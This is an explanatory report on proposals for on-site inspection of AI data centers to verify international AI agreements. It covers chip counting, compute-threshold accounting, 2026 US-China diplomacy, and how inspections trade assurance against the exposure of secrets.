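# On-site inspection of AI data centers for treaty verification: secrets, inspectors and scale

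## What data center inspection means and why it is proposed

On-site inspection of AI data centers is a proposed way to check whether a state is keeping an agreement that limits AI development. The state reports where its large computing sites are and what they contain. Inspectors from a rival government or an international organization then enter the sites and compare what they find with the report. Governments have run inspections of this kind for decades at missile bases, nuclear plants and chemical factories, but as of early December 2026 no AI treaty with on-site inspections is known to be in force. There is a small literature of proposals, most of it written since 2023, which draws heavily on the older treaties.

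### Inside an AI data center

The basic unit of an AI data center is the AI chip, a specialized processor that companies use in large numbers to train or run AI models. Chips sit on circuit boards inside servers, commonly eight to a server, and the servers slide into racks, metal cabinets about as tall as a person. Some newer designs fit several dozen chips into a single rack. Fast cables connect the chips within a rack and the racks with each other. Training a large model requires these connections because thousands of chips work on one computation and constantly exchange intermediate results.

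Much of the remaining space and equipment is for power and cooling, such as transformers, backup supplies, pumps and chillers. Nearly all the electricity entering the building leaves as heat, which makes a big site hard to hide. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note that commercial satellites could spot the specialized cooling units, and infrared images could reveal a computing facility even when its owner has hidden it from ordinary cameras.

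Inspectors visiting a data center can identify the hardware much more easily than the workload, the literature's term for the job the chips are doing. A rack training a new model looks the same from the aisle as one answering users' questions.

### Why the controls fall on chips

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Anyone with access can copy data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto a drive. A chip, however, is a physical object that is in one place at a time and can carry a serial number. The leading chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a large collection of them leaves a trail of purchases and shipments.

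Wasil and colleagues point out that only a few organizations can manufacture advanced chips, and that the latest generation depends on machines from one company, ASML. These lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. An inspector who knows how many of them a factory has can work out an upper limit on its output.

Counting chips also helps check whether a state is keeping to an agreement's limits. Many proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the rules apply, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP; later ones have used more. As a rough illustration, suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Then 5,000 such chips perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second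 and reach 10^25 in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Inspectors who know how many chips a state has and how long it has had them can therefore estimate the largest training run it could have completed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Hidden sites may be difficult to detect. Advances in distributed training, in which several sites share one training run, will also allow many data centers to act as one, so inspecting buildings individually is a poor means of control. They propose locating the chips either at the factory or through a declaration that inspectors confirm, then monitoring them from then on. They would monitor data centers too, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target. This approach fails if smugglers can get chips out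 of the supply chain before anyone has counted them.

### Declaration, verification, enforcement

An inspection regime starts with a declaration, in which the inspected party (the state and the companies under it) lists its data centers, chips and perhaps workloads. A data center on the list is called a declared site, and one missing from the list that should be on it is called an undeclared site.

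Verification means finding out whether the declaration is true and whether the declared activity follows the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three tasks. The verifier must establish that the declared models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties. It must account for all use of the data centers it knows about. It must also satisfy itself that nobody is running a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. Visiting a declared site helps little with this third task unless the inspectors have an independent estimate of how many chips should be there.

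Baker and colleagues also give the strategic reason for verification. A state that limits its own AI work while a rival continues may fall behind and gain little safety, so governments may refuse to agree to rules if they cannot check that others are following them. According to Wasil and colleagues, good verification is very likely to detect a violation, and to do so before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

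Enforcement is what states do once they believe that someone has broken the rules. Inspectors produce findings, and governments decide what to do about them. Wasil and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate subject and say only that the response should fit the offence, so evidence of small-scale chip smuggling calls for a milder response than evidence of a forbidden training run.

Inspections come in several kinds, each with a precedent in arms control. A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site under a schedule or quota, not prompted by an accusation. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors confirmed, for example, how many reentry vehicles (the part of a missile that carries the warhead) were on a deployed missile. Wasil and colleagues see these inspections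 as a possible model for data centers because they were limited in number, highly structured and mostly concerned with counting hardware.

Continuous monitoring means keeping inspectors or their instruments at a site permanently. The 1991 START I treaty provided for it at specific facilities. At a data center, its purpose would be to catch tampering as it happens, whereas a periodic visit could only find traces afterwards.

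A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party requests because it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such inspections, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons would carry out. In an AI treaty, the natural target would be a building that the other side had never declared.

### Where the proposal comes from

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on monitoring large training runs is an early source for much of this. Wasil and colleagues cite it for the idea that chips could log their activity, and inspectors would read the logs to check that the chips had run only licensed code and stayed within agreed limits. Scher and Thiergart cite it for the idea that a verifier could re-run part of a declared workload on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results agree.

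Wasil and colleagues then placed inspection among ten verification methods. Five, including satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers, need no consent from the suspected state. Two would rely on features inside the chips that could report where the chips are or what they are doing. The other three are visits to data centers, chip factories and the offices of AI developers. At a data center, inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the site's computing power, look for signs of tampering and examine records of large training runs. The researchers present their paper as only a first overview, and they acknowledge that a data center inspection would probably not detect a forbidden training run unless the chips kept activity logs.

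Later researchers disagree about how much inspections are worth. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, take the more favorable view. Most of the technical methods they survey need years of research, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras at once if governments let them in. Physical access, they write, "can often substitute" for technology that nobody has built yet. That seems right as far as engineering goes, but they assume substantial political will from the outset, and the host has to show foreigners more when the instruments can do less.

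Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organization RAND, build their system differently. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
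- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

This list does not include inspection visits as a separate layer, but the two reports may be closer than that suggests. Somebody has to install the interception devices and sensors, and the side that relies on them will want to know that nobody has tampered with them since, which is hard to confirm if its people never enter the building. Baker and colleagues also accept that a determined state could probably get around the hardware layers until research has advanced, and that the methods relying on people would be available first. So physical access remains important in the near term on their account too, even if they would like to depend on it less eventually.

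*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, includes human inspectors in its survey of verification components. One obstacle it discusses is that a single good piece of evidence can show that a state has broken the rules, but proving compliance means accounting for everything the state could have done. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), published later that year, is a full draft of an agreement that such methods might help verify. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and verify the cap by tracking chips.

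### The political position in December 2026

In 2026 the idea of deliberately slowing AI development spread from research papers to AI companies. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading firms signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers wanted the means to arrange a pause but did not ask for one. Fortune's report on the letter (2026) noted that some experts favor a deal modeled on nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides.

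In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of those firms, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan starts with outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, then moves to common standards among companies in democratic countries, and finally to an attempt at global coordination. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needs pacing. The evaluators are the closest thing in the plan to an inspectorate, but they would be there at the company's invitation and would not represent a foreign power. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China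 advanced chips.

Governments have done much less. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in late September, both countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which closely match, except that the US statement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but the quoted passages set no limits on development and so contain nothing to verify. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for notifying each other of incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

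The picture changed little in the autumn. In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report in which Trump said that both leaders want regulations, while VOA quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Within the United States, six companies signed a White House accord in September that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies are to hire external auditors under the accord by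 the end of the year. The companies choose these auditors themselves, and no other state can inspect them.

The concentration of AI computing capacity in two countries favors an inspection treaty. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of world capacity at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If those figures are about right, a treaty between the two governments would cover nine tenths of the world's capacity. This advantage may not last, because the more chips China makes for itself, the more a chip count will depend on access to Chinese factories as well as Chinese data centers. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told reporters that China is ordering few of the American chips it may still buy because it is trying to develop its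 own, though he thinks it is many years behind.

### Secrets, people and numbers

If the politics changed and both governments wanted a treaty, they would first have to deal with secrecy. Data centers hold model weights, code and customer data of great commercial and military value, and inspectors with enough access to verify a great deal could usually learn some of these secrets too. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to see what tasks the chips perform. Nobody has shown in practice what level of access would meet both conditions.

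Inspectors are also hard to choose, because the people who understand AI hardware well enough to notice when something is wrong are the ones a host has most reason to suspect of spying. Both sides still have to tolerate them, possibly for years.

The number of sites may be as difficult a problem as secrets or inspectors. Distributed training could allow collections of around 5,000 chips, or only 625 eight-chip servers, to join a large covert training run. Scher and Thiergart conclude that it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small data centers. If so, inspectors would quickly use up a quota like New START's 18 visits a year.

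## Deciding what a visit must establish

A treaty might forbid any training run above a certain size. An inspector in a data center cannot see the size of a training run, so negotiators have to break the rule into smaller questions, such as how many chips are in the building and what each chip did last month. Inspectors can answer some of these questions by looking, but others require records or instruments. Negotiators should find out what each question requires while they are still drafting the treaty.

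### Four claims behind one rule

Baker and colleagues took a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and adapted it to computing. In full, it splits the first of the three tasks described earlier in two, which gives four subgoals, each of which is a claim to verify:

1. Declared uses are reported accurately. The chips really did the training, the answering of users or the non-AI work that the inspected party reported.
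2. Declared uses have the required properties. For example, a model passed a safety test, or its training data contained no banned biological sequences.
3. Declared clusters have no unreported use. A cluster is a large group of chips under one owner's control.
4. No undeclared clusters exist, either at separate sites or in an unreported part of a known data center.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. "Large-scale" means thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and the framework does not cover smaller projects. The first two claims are separate because a state can break a rule while reporting truthfully. For example, it might declare a training run that lacked a required approval and hope nobody notices.

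The inspected party declares which clusters it owns and how it uses them. Visits mainly test the declarations of ownership. These are also less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations of use would include model weights, training data and code, so the researchers want secure computers to check them without exposing their contents.

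The four subgoals also show where a regime is weak. Suppose its detection probability, the chance of detecting a violation of a given size, is 90 percent for false reports, 85 percent for missing properties, 80 percent for unreported use and 20 percent for undeclared clusters. A state that knows these figures and wants to cheat will build an undeclared cluster, so the regime has about a 20 percent chance of catching it. Extra visits to declared sites might raise the first three figures, but the chance of catching this state would stay the same.

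Baker and colleagues attach two caveats to this weakest-link argument. The easiest violation to hide may cost so much more than the others that a cheating state prefers a riskier one. A state could also combine several small violations, each below the size that inspectors look for. One remedy is a safety margin, such as checking each subgoal against half the treaty's limit. The argument still seems a sound guide to spending, because it discourages sending more inspectors to declared sites when the main gap in verification is elsewhere.

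How much a visit can contribute depends heavily on the rule. A cap on each site's computing capacity is nearly ideal for inspectors because they can count the chips. A ban on certain AI research is almost impossible to verify this way, since the research may need very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models took less computing capacity than a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips provides. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

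### What inspectors can examine

Wasil and colleagues' list of inspectable items starts with chip identifiers. Without them, an inspector who finds eight chips in a server cannot tell whether a colleague counted the same eight at another site last week. An identifier can be a secret digital key inside the chip, but *Verification for International AI Governance* also mentions a much cheaper option, which is to apply adhesive glitter and photograph it. The flecks settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. A match proves that a listed chip is in the building during the visit, but it doesn't show where the chip was before or whether other chips were left off the list.

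Inspectors can also check the chip models. They can then find each model's rated speed and, if the treaty allows only approved models, look for others. However, a chip's casing is poor evidence of what is inside, and advanced chips are very difficult to check after manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of verification methods, describes an auditing scheme whose strictest level includes destroying sample chips to test them. The scheme's designers think that level is not yet feasible.

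Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed gives the site's total capacity. This is almost enough to determine whether a site complies with a capacity cap. Under a cap on training runs, it only shows the most computation the site could have done.

To check for tampering, inspectors could seal servers the way the IAEA seals containers of nuclear material. Each IAEA seal has its own identifier and shows whether someone has opened the container. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the server since the last visit, but somebody may have altered the contents before the sealing or changed the software over the network.

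Inspectors can walk through a site and confirm that the required locks, guards and access controls exist, but the walk will not show them whether these measures would stop a capable foreign intelligence service. *Verification for International AI Governance* reported in 2025 that no civilian AI data center was believed to be robust against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

That leaves the chips' activity logs and the related records of large training runs, the only items on the list that directly concern how the chips are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites START I as a precedent for sharing such data. Under that treaty, each side shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. The precedent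 is only partly reassuring, because the other side can pick up some of a missile's radio transmissions with its own antennas, whereas a chip's log stays in the building until the operator hands it over.

Anyone who can replace the software that starts a chip and controls what runs on it can also falsify the log, because that software would normally write it. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by letting the chip start only with approved software. A secret key inside the chip then signs the log entries so that later changes can be detected. Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could defeat current versions. In typical designs, the chip's manufacturer also decides which software to approve, so a rival state would have to trust a foreign company. Unless the chips are fully tamper-proof, inspectors would have to visit and examine some of them at random for signs of interference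 before relying on the log.

### Presence and use

Most of the list concerns which hardware is at the site and in what condition, while most proposed AI rules concern how that hardware is used. Identifying the hardware reveals little about its use because AI chips are general-purpose. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, since both tasks consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An inspector might ask to see which jobs are running, but the operator chose the jobs' names and can start different jobs after the inspector leaves.

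A compute threshold makes this even harder, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one may be identical on the day of the visit and differ only in how long they continue.

According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed power readings from inside a data center do not yet reliably reveal what kind of workload is running, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Scher and Thiergart add that a state could accept somewhat slower training to make it resemble ordinary service to users.

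Stationing inspectors at the site permanently would not be enough either. The draft superintelligence agreement calls for continuous on-site verification of total chip usage at declared clusters, and it cites American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. A meat inspector can look at the carcass, but an inspector in a server hall would see the same racks every day and could notice tampering much more easily than a forbidden computation.

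Negotiators can narrow the gap by writing rules about things that are visible. Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Chips training a large model together have to exchange a lot of data, and the slow connections would prevent that. Text answers to users could still get through. Inspectors and cameras could check the networking equipment without seeing any code. However, some permitted work, such as handling video, might also become impractical, and new training methods that need less communication could make the limit useless.

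### Comparing the building with its plans

In nuclear safeguards, design information verification means that a state gives the IAEA the plans of a nuclear facility and inspectors compare the building with them, ideally during construction. At a data center, the plans would show the rooms, power supply, cooling and cable routes. If they showed 300 megawatts for chips that need 150, the operator might intend to expand, or there might be an unreported second cluster. Inspectors would want an explanation, and they would know which parts of the building to revisit.

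This is the main way a visit serves the fourth subgoal, since an unreported cluster inside a known data center needs space, electricity and cooling like any other. It also helps inspectors check for training distributed across several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that data infrastructure is physical, so the inspected party can show that a building has no communication links beyond those it has disclosed.

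Inspectors can see more during construction, before walls and floors cover the ducts and cable routes. At a finished site they have to rely much more on the owner's drawings, and many of the data centers that a treaty would cover are already built. The survey also warns that miniaturization has made possible forms of tampering that inspectors in earlier decades did not have to consider, so building designs would have to take them into account.

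Plans also go out of date as operators replace failed equipment and install new generations of chips. According to the survey, inspectors would work intensively at the start and return when the operator wants to change the hardware, when the other side demands a challenge inspection, or at random. A site that changes its hardware often could need almost as much inspection as a new one. Even perfect plans cover only the buildings that the inspected party has declared.

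### Interviews with site staff

Staff can tell inspectors things about a site that its hardware does not show. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview facility personnel, and the IAEA can interview staff at declared nuclear sites. At a data center, inspectors might separately ask several technicians which halls opened this year and how many servers they replaced, then compare the answers with each other and with the repair records.

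Baker and colleagues think interviews could help with all four subgoals, including the one on undeclared clusters. Interviews may also help people who want to report a violation. Wasil and colleagues note that a determined state could block employees from contacting the inspectorate, and they suggest regular in-person conversations as a way around this.

Interviews work only if people who know about a violation cannot lie convincingly. A state with a lot at stake could keep witnesses away from the inspectors or hire only people it is sure are loyal. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, but a witness may not speak freely in front of an official from the government being accused. Lie detectors are unlikely to solve the problem. In the US, the CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established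 that the tests work for screening. Scher would treat even weak signals as a reason to investigate further.

Inspectors should give little weight to an interview that raises no concerns and much more to one that contradicts the records. It also matters whom they interview, because technicians are likely to know which machines arrived and left but may not know what the machines were computing. To learn that, inspectors would need to interview the engineers who submitted the jobs, who may work in another city or for another company.

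### A compute threshold at a site of 100,000 chips

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and a state has declared a data center with 100,000 chips. The treaty must first define a run. If further training of an existing model does not count toward the model's total, a developer could split one large run into several permitted ones.

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that, as in the earlier illustration, the whole site performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. By counting the chips accurately, inspectors can therefore establish that the site could break the rule about once a month, but not that it has complied.

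Scher and Thiergart describe a way to close this gap by accounting for chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The inspected state shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that a forbidden run could not fit into the rest. In a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours. At 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 8 percent of the year's total, so the state would have to account for more than 92 percent of the total to rule out such a run.

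That margin would shrink if skilled engineers got 50 percent of the rated speed out of the chips instead of 40. A forbidden run would then need only 56 million chip-hours, and the state would have to account for about 94 percent of the site's yearly chip-hours. If ten such sites shared the run equally, each would contribute less than 1 percent of its yearly chip-hours, and the state would have to account for more than 99 percent at every site. Because small violations at several sites can add up to a forbidden run, inspectors cannot clear one site without considering the others.

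The table sorts the evidence for this example by source. The trusted cluster in the third row is a small set of computers, secured by both sides, that checks secret records and releases only a short result.

| Question | What a visit supplies | What records supply | What instruments must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there 100,000 chips of the declared type? | Chip count, types and identifiers | Inventory, delivery and repair records | Cameras watching the chips between visits |
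| Is there an unreported cluster in the building? | Comparison of rooms, power and cooling with the plans | Building plans and electricity bills | Continuous power measurements |
| Did the chips run the reported workloads? | Very little, apart from contradictions in interviews | Logs of each job, with the chips and hours it used | Re-running of selected work on a trusted cluster |
| Did any reported run exceed 10^26 operations? | Nothing | Size of each run, including earlier training of the same model | Confirmation that the records match the actual run |
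| Are more than 92 percent of chip-hours accounted for? | The number of chips, and so the total of 876 million chip-hours | Chip-hours used by each workload | Independent measurement of how much the chips worked |
| Did the chips take part in a run at another site? | Cables leaving the building | Reports of shared workloads from all sites | Measurement of data entering and leaving |
| Are the logs and instruments reliable? | Condition of seals and signs of tampering | Repair and access records | Signed logs and enclosures that register tampering |

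The checks in these columns are at very different stages of readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Two months later, Scher lists verifying chip use among the methods that still need significant research. If the two governments signed this treaty now, inspectors could confirm that the site had 876 million chip-hours available in a year, but they would largely have to take the operator's word for how it used them. For an agreement that has to work soon, a limit on capacity or on the connections between chips would be much easier to inspect.

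## Listing the secrets a visit could expose

To check a site of 100,000 chips, inspectors would want building plans, repair records, job logs and power readings. A rival's intelligence service would want the same things. Before a government agrees to any rule on access, it needs to know which secrets it could lose, how much harm each loss would do, and what kind of access would cause it.

That assessment has to start from what rivals can already get. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. The investigators say they learned, in conversations with security officials and data center operators, of an attack on a leading US company's AI data center in which intellectual property was stolen. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how often such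 thefts happen. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, describes AI data centers as tempting targets for theft and sabotage by China and Russia.

A visit therefore does harm only if it gives a rival something it could not have stolen over the network or photographed from orbit. But visits also weaken some defenses directly. An article in Lawfare recommends standards for controlling access to sensitive data centers, screening staff and vetting incoming hardware, and a foreign inspector carrying a measuring device is an exception to all three.

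### What is at stake, and who could learn it

According to Baker and colleagues, arms control negotiators have worried most about leaks that endanger a state's security and less about trade secrets. AI data centers blur this distinction because one file of model weights can be both a company's main product and a military asset. This table puts first the losses that would help a rival most and that the host could not undo, though any ranking of the secrets is partly a judgment.

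The columns stand for three kinds of access. The walking inspector has an escort and a notebook. The inspector with instruments can also attach or install measuring devices. The holder of the inspection records may never have visited the site.

| Secret, most damaging first | Walking inspector | Inspector with instruments | Holder of the inspection records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes, if a device can read data on the servers or network; no, if it only measures power | Only if the records include stored models |
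| Military or intelligence workloads | Perhaps that they exist, from guarded rooms or separate staff | Their size and timing | Which sites run them, and when activity rises |
| Training methods and code | Scraps, from screens and conversations | Some from the traffic between chips; nearly all with full access to the software | Much, if the job logs are detailed |
| Security arrangements | Many of them | Most, including weak points in the network | Yes, for every inspected site |
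| The site's value as a target | Yes | Yes, more precisely | Yes, and how it compares with other sites |
| Customer data | Almost none | Yes, if a device can read network traffic | Customers' names and usage, if the logs include them |
| Cluster design | Much of it: racks, cabling, cooling | Nearly all | Yes, from plans and inventories |

Weights come first because a rival who copies them gets a trained model without paying for the training, and the host cannot take the copy back. A company might rank its training methods higher, since weights go out of date, while a good method would also improve the thief's next model. A defense ministry would probably put military workloads at the top. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a future treaty may have to cover even this work.

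Security arrangements rank lower because the host can change them after a leak, but until it does, the leaked details may give access to everything ranked above them. Customer data ranks low only because the table measures national advantage. For the people whose private conversations or medical questions leak, it could be the worst item in the table. Cluster design ranks last because much of it comes from suppliers who sell to many customers.

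An inspector walking through a data center learns very little about weights, methods or customers, so a visit limited to counting chips mainly exposes the building and its defenses. The serious risks come from instruments and depend on what each device can read. For example, a network probe could be used to copy a model, but a power meter could not. The damage from sharing records depends on how detailed they are.

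Declaring ownership is therefore less risky than declaring use, but it is not harmless. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that a large AI site has a fixed, known address, so an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade" a nation's AI capability. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Satellites already reveal most locations, but an accurate chip count for every building would also show which ones are most worth attacking.

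### When assurance costs too much

These losses can decide whether states agree to a treaty at all. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races cost both sides a great deal, because letting the other side inspect also reveals things that would help it in a war or an arms race. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

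They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. The state that might arm also decides whether to let monitors in. Suppose that in any given period a secret weapons effort succeeds with probability λ, and that the monitor notices an unsuccessful effort with probability τ. Success would gain the cheater G, and each attempt costs k. S is the benefit of the deal that the monitor can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, the deal deters cheating when

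[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapon appears or because the monitor notices the work beforehand. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the monitor must have at least a 17 percent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the monitor needs about a 44 percent chance. The faster cheating pays off, the more closely the monitor has to look, which is a problem for AI treaties.

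The host will also set an upper limit on how far it opens up. The more it reveals, the more the monitor could use in a conflict, and the host can foresee that at some point the monitor would do better to exploit this knowledge than to keep the deal. If the host's limit in the example allowed a detection probability of 30 percent, the two states could reach a deal in the slow case but not in the fast one. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring did not threaten the host's security, a deal would always be possible in their model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

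Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and its Special Security Office. The office was responsible for concealing the weapons programs, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Under an AI treaty, too, a host that refuses inspectors access may be protecting something the treaty does not cover.

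An inspection can also expose a weakness. Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It feared that France would stop trusting its promise of protection against Germany if inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A government that boasts about its AI capacity might be as reluctant to let anyone see that half its chips are broken or idle.

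Negotiators can sometimes redesign an inspection so that it reveals less. In the talks on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

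The model fits these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman picked the cases themselves, and the model counts harm only to the extent that it affects a conflict. The problem is also worse for data centers than for missile factories, because an inspector who examined a missile could not take it home, whereas someone who copies an AI model's weights leaves with the capability the treaty is meant to restrain. The upper limit on openness is probably much lower for inspections that involve access to the servers than for a walk through the building.

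Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at sites owned by civilian firms that play no part in national security. Many commercial data centers would meet this description if governments ran their secret workloads elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice.

### Easy to see, hard to tell apart

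Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more about things outside the treaty when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

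They classified 24 weapons technologies and found five in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement reached on any of these while it was in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing inspection system.

Nuclear technology is the encouraging comparison. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so states accepted intrusive inspections. They could accept them because nuclear facilities are largely separate from the rest of the military and the economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to the nuclear industry.

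Vaynman and Volpe expect "insurmountable challenges" for AI and suggest that states regulate behavior instead of capabilities. They have less evidence for this than for the rest of the paper. They are considering military AI systems and algorithms, not data centers. They left components such as microprocessors out of the 24 technologies, partly to avoid easy confirmations of their theory. AI is not among the cases either, so the forecast is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

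In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The building is large and fixed in place like a silo, but it can be put to very different uses, like a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An operator can switch from permitted to forbidden work by starting a different job, and Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability partly by the speed of such conversion. Integration is also high, since one cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

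How well data centers fit the dead zone depends on what the treaty limits. If it caps the number of chips, inspectors do not need to know what the chips are doing. Data centers then look more like combat aircraft, which are also deeply integrated but easy to recognize. States managed to limit aircraft in Europe in 1990 with inspections restricted in time and place. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can count aircraft on a runway, but someone has to go inside a data center to count chips. If the treaty instead limits what the chips compute, data centers fit the dead zone almost exactly.

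A technology can also stop being a hard case, or become one. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used similar launch pads, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. Satellites and spacecraft became harder cases as they took on more kinds of work. A government could make AI inspections safer by moving its military workloads into separate buildings, but inspectors would then need another way to check those buildings.

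### What harmless records add up to

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that a treaty might reveal too much even if it kept inspectors away from weights, code and secret workloads and collected only totals. He examines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold and let a jointly governed technical body monitor it. A series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Combining these data with satellite images, power use, hiring and scientific publications could help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready or how much computing power the state could mobilize in a crisis.

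Even a weekly figure for the share of chips in use can reveal secrets. In a made-up example, a site with 100,000 chips reports 95 percent for ten weeks, 30 percent for two, and then 95 percent again. An analyst would guess that one long training run had ended and another had begun, and would start watching for a new model. If a second site of the same size reports 60 percent all year, the state has the equivalent of about 40,000 chips in reserve there. The host cannot simply withhold these figures, because accounting for chip-hours depends on them.

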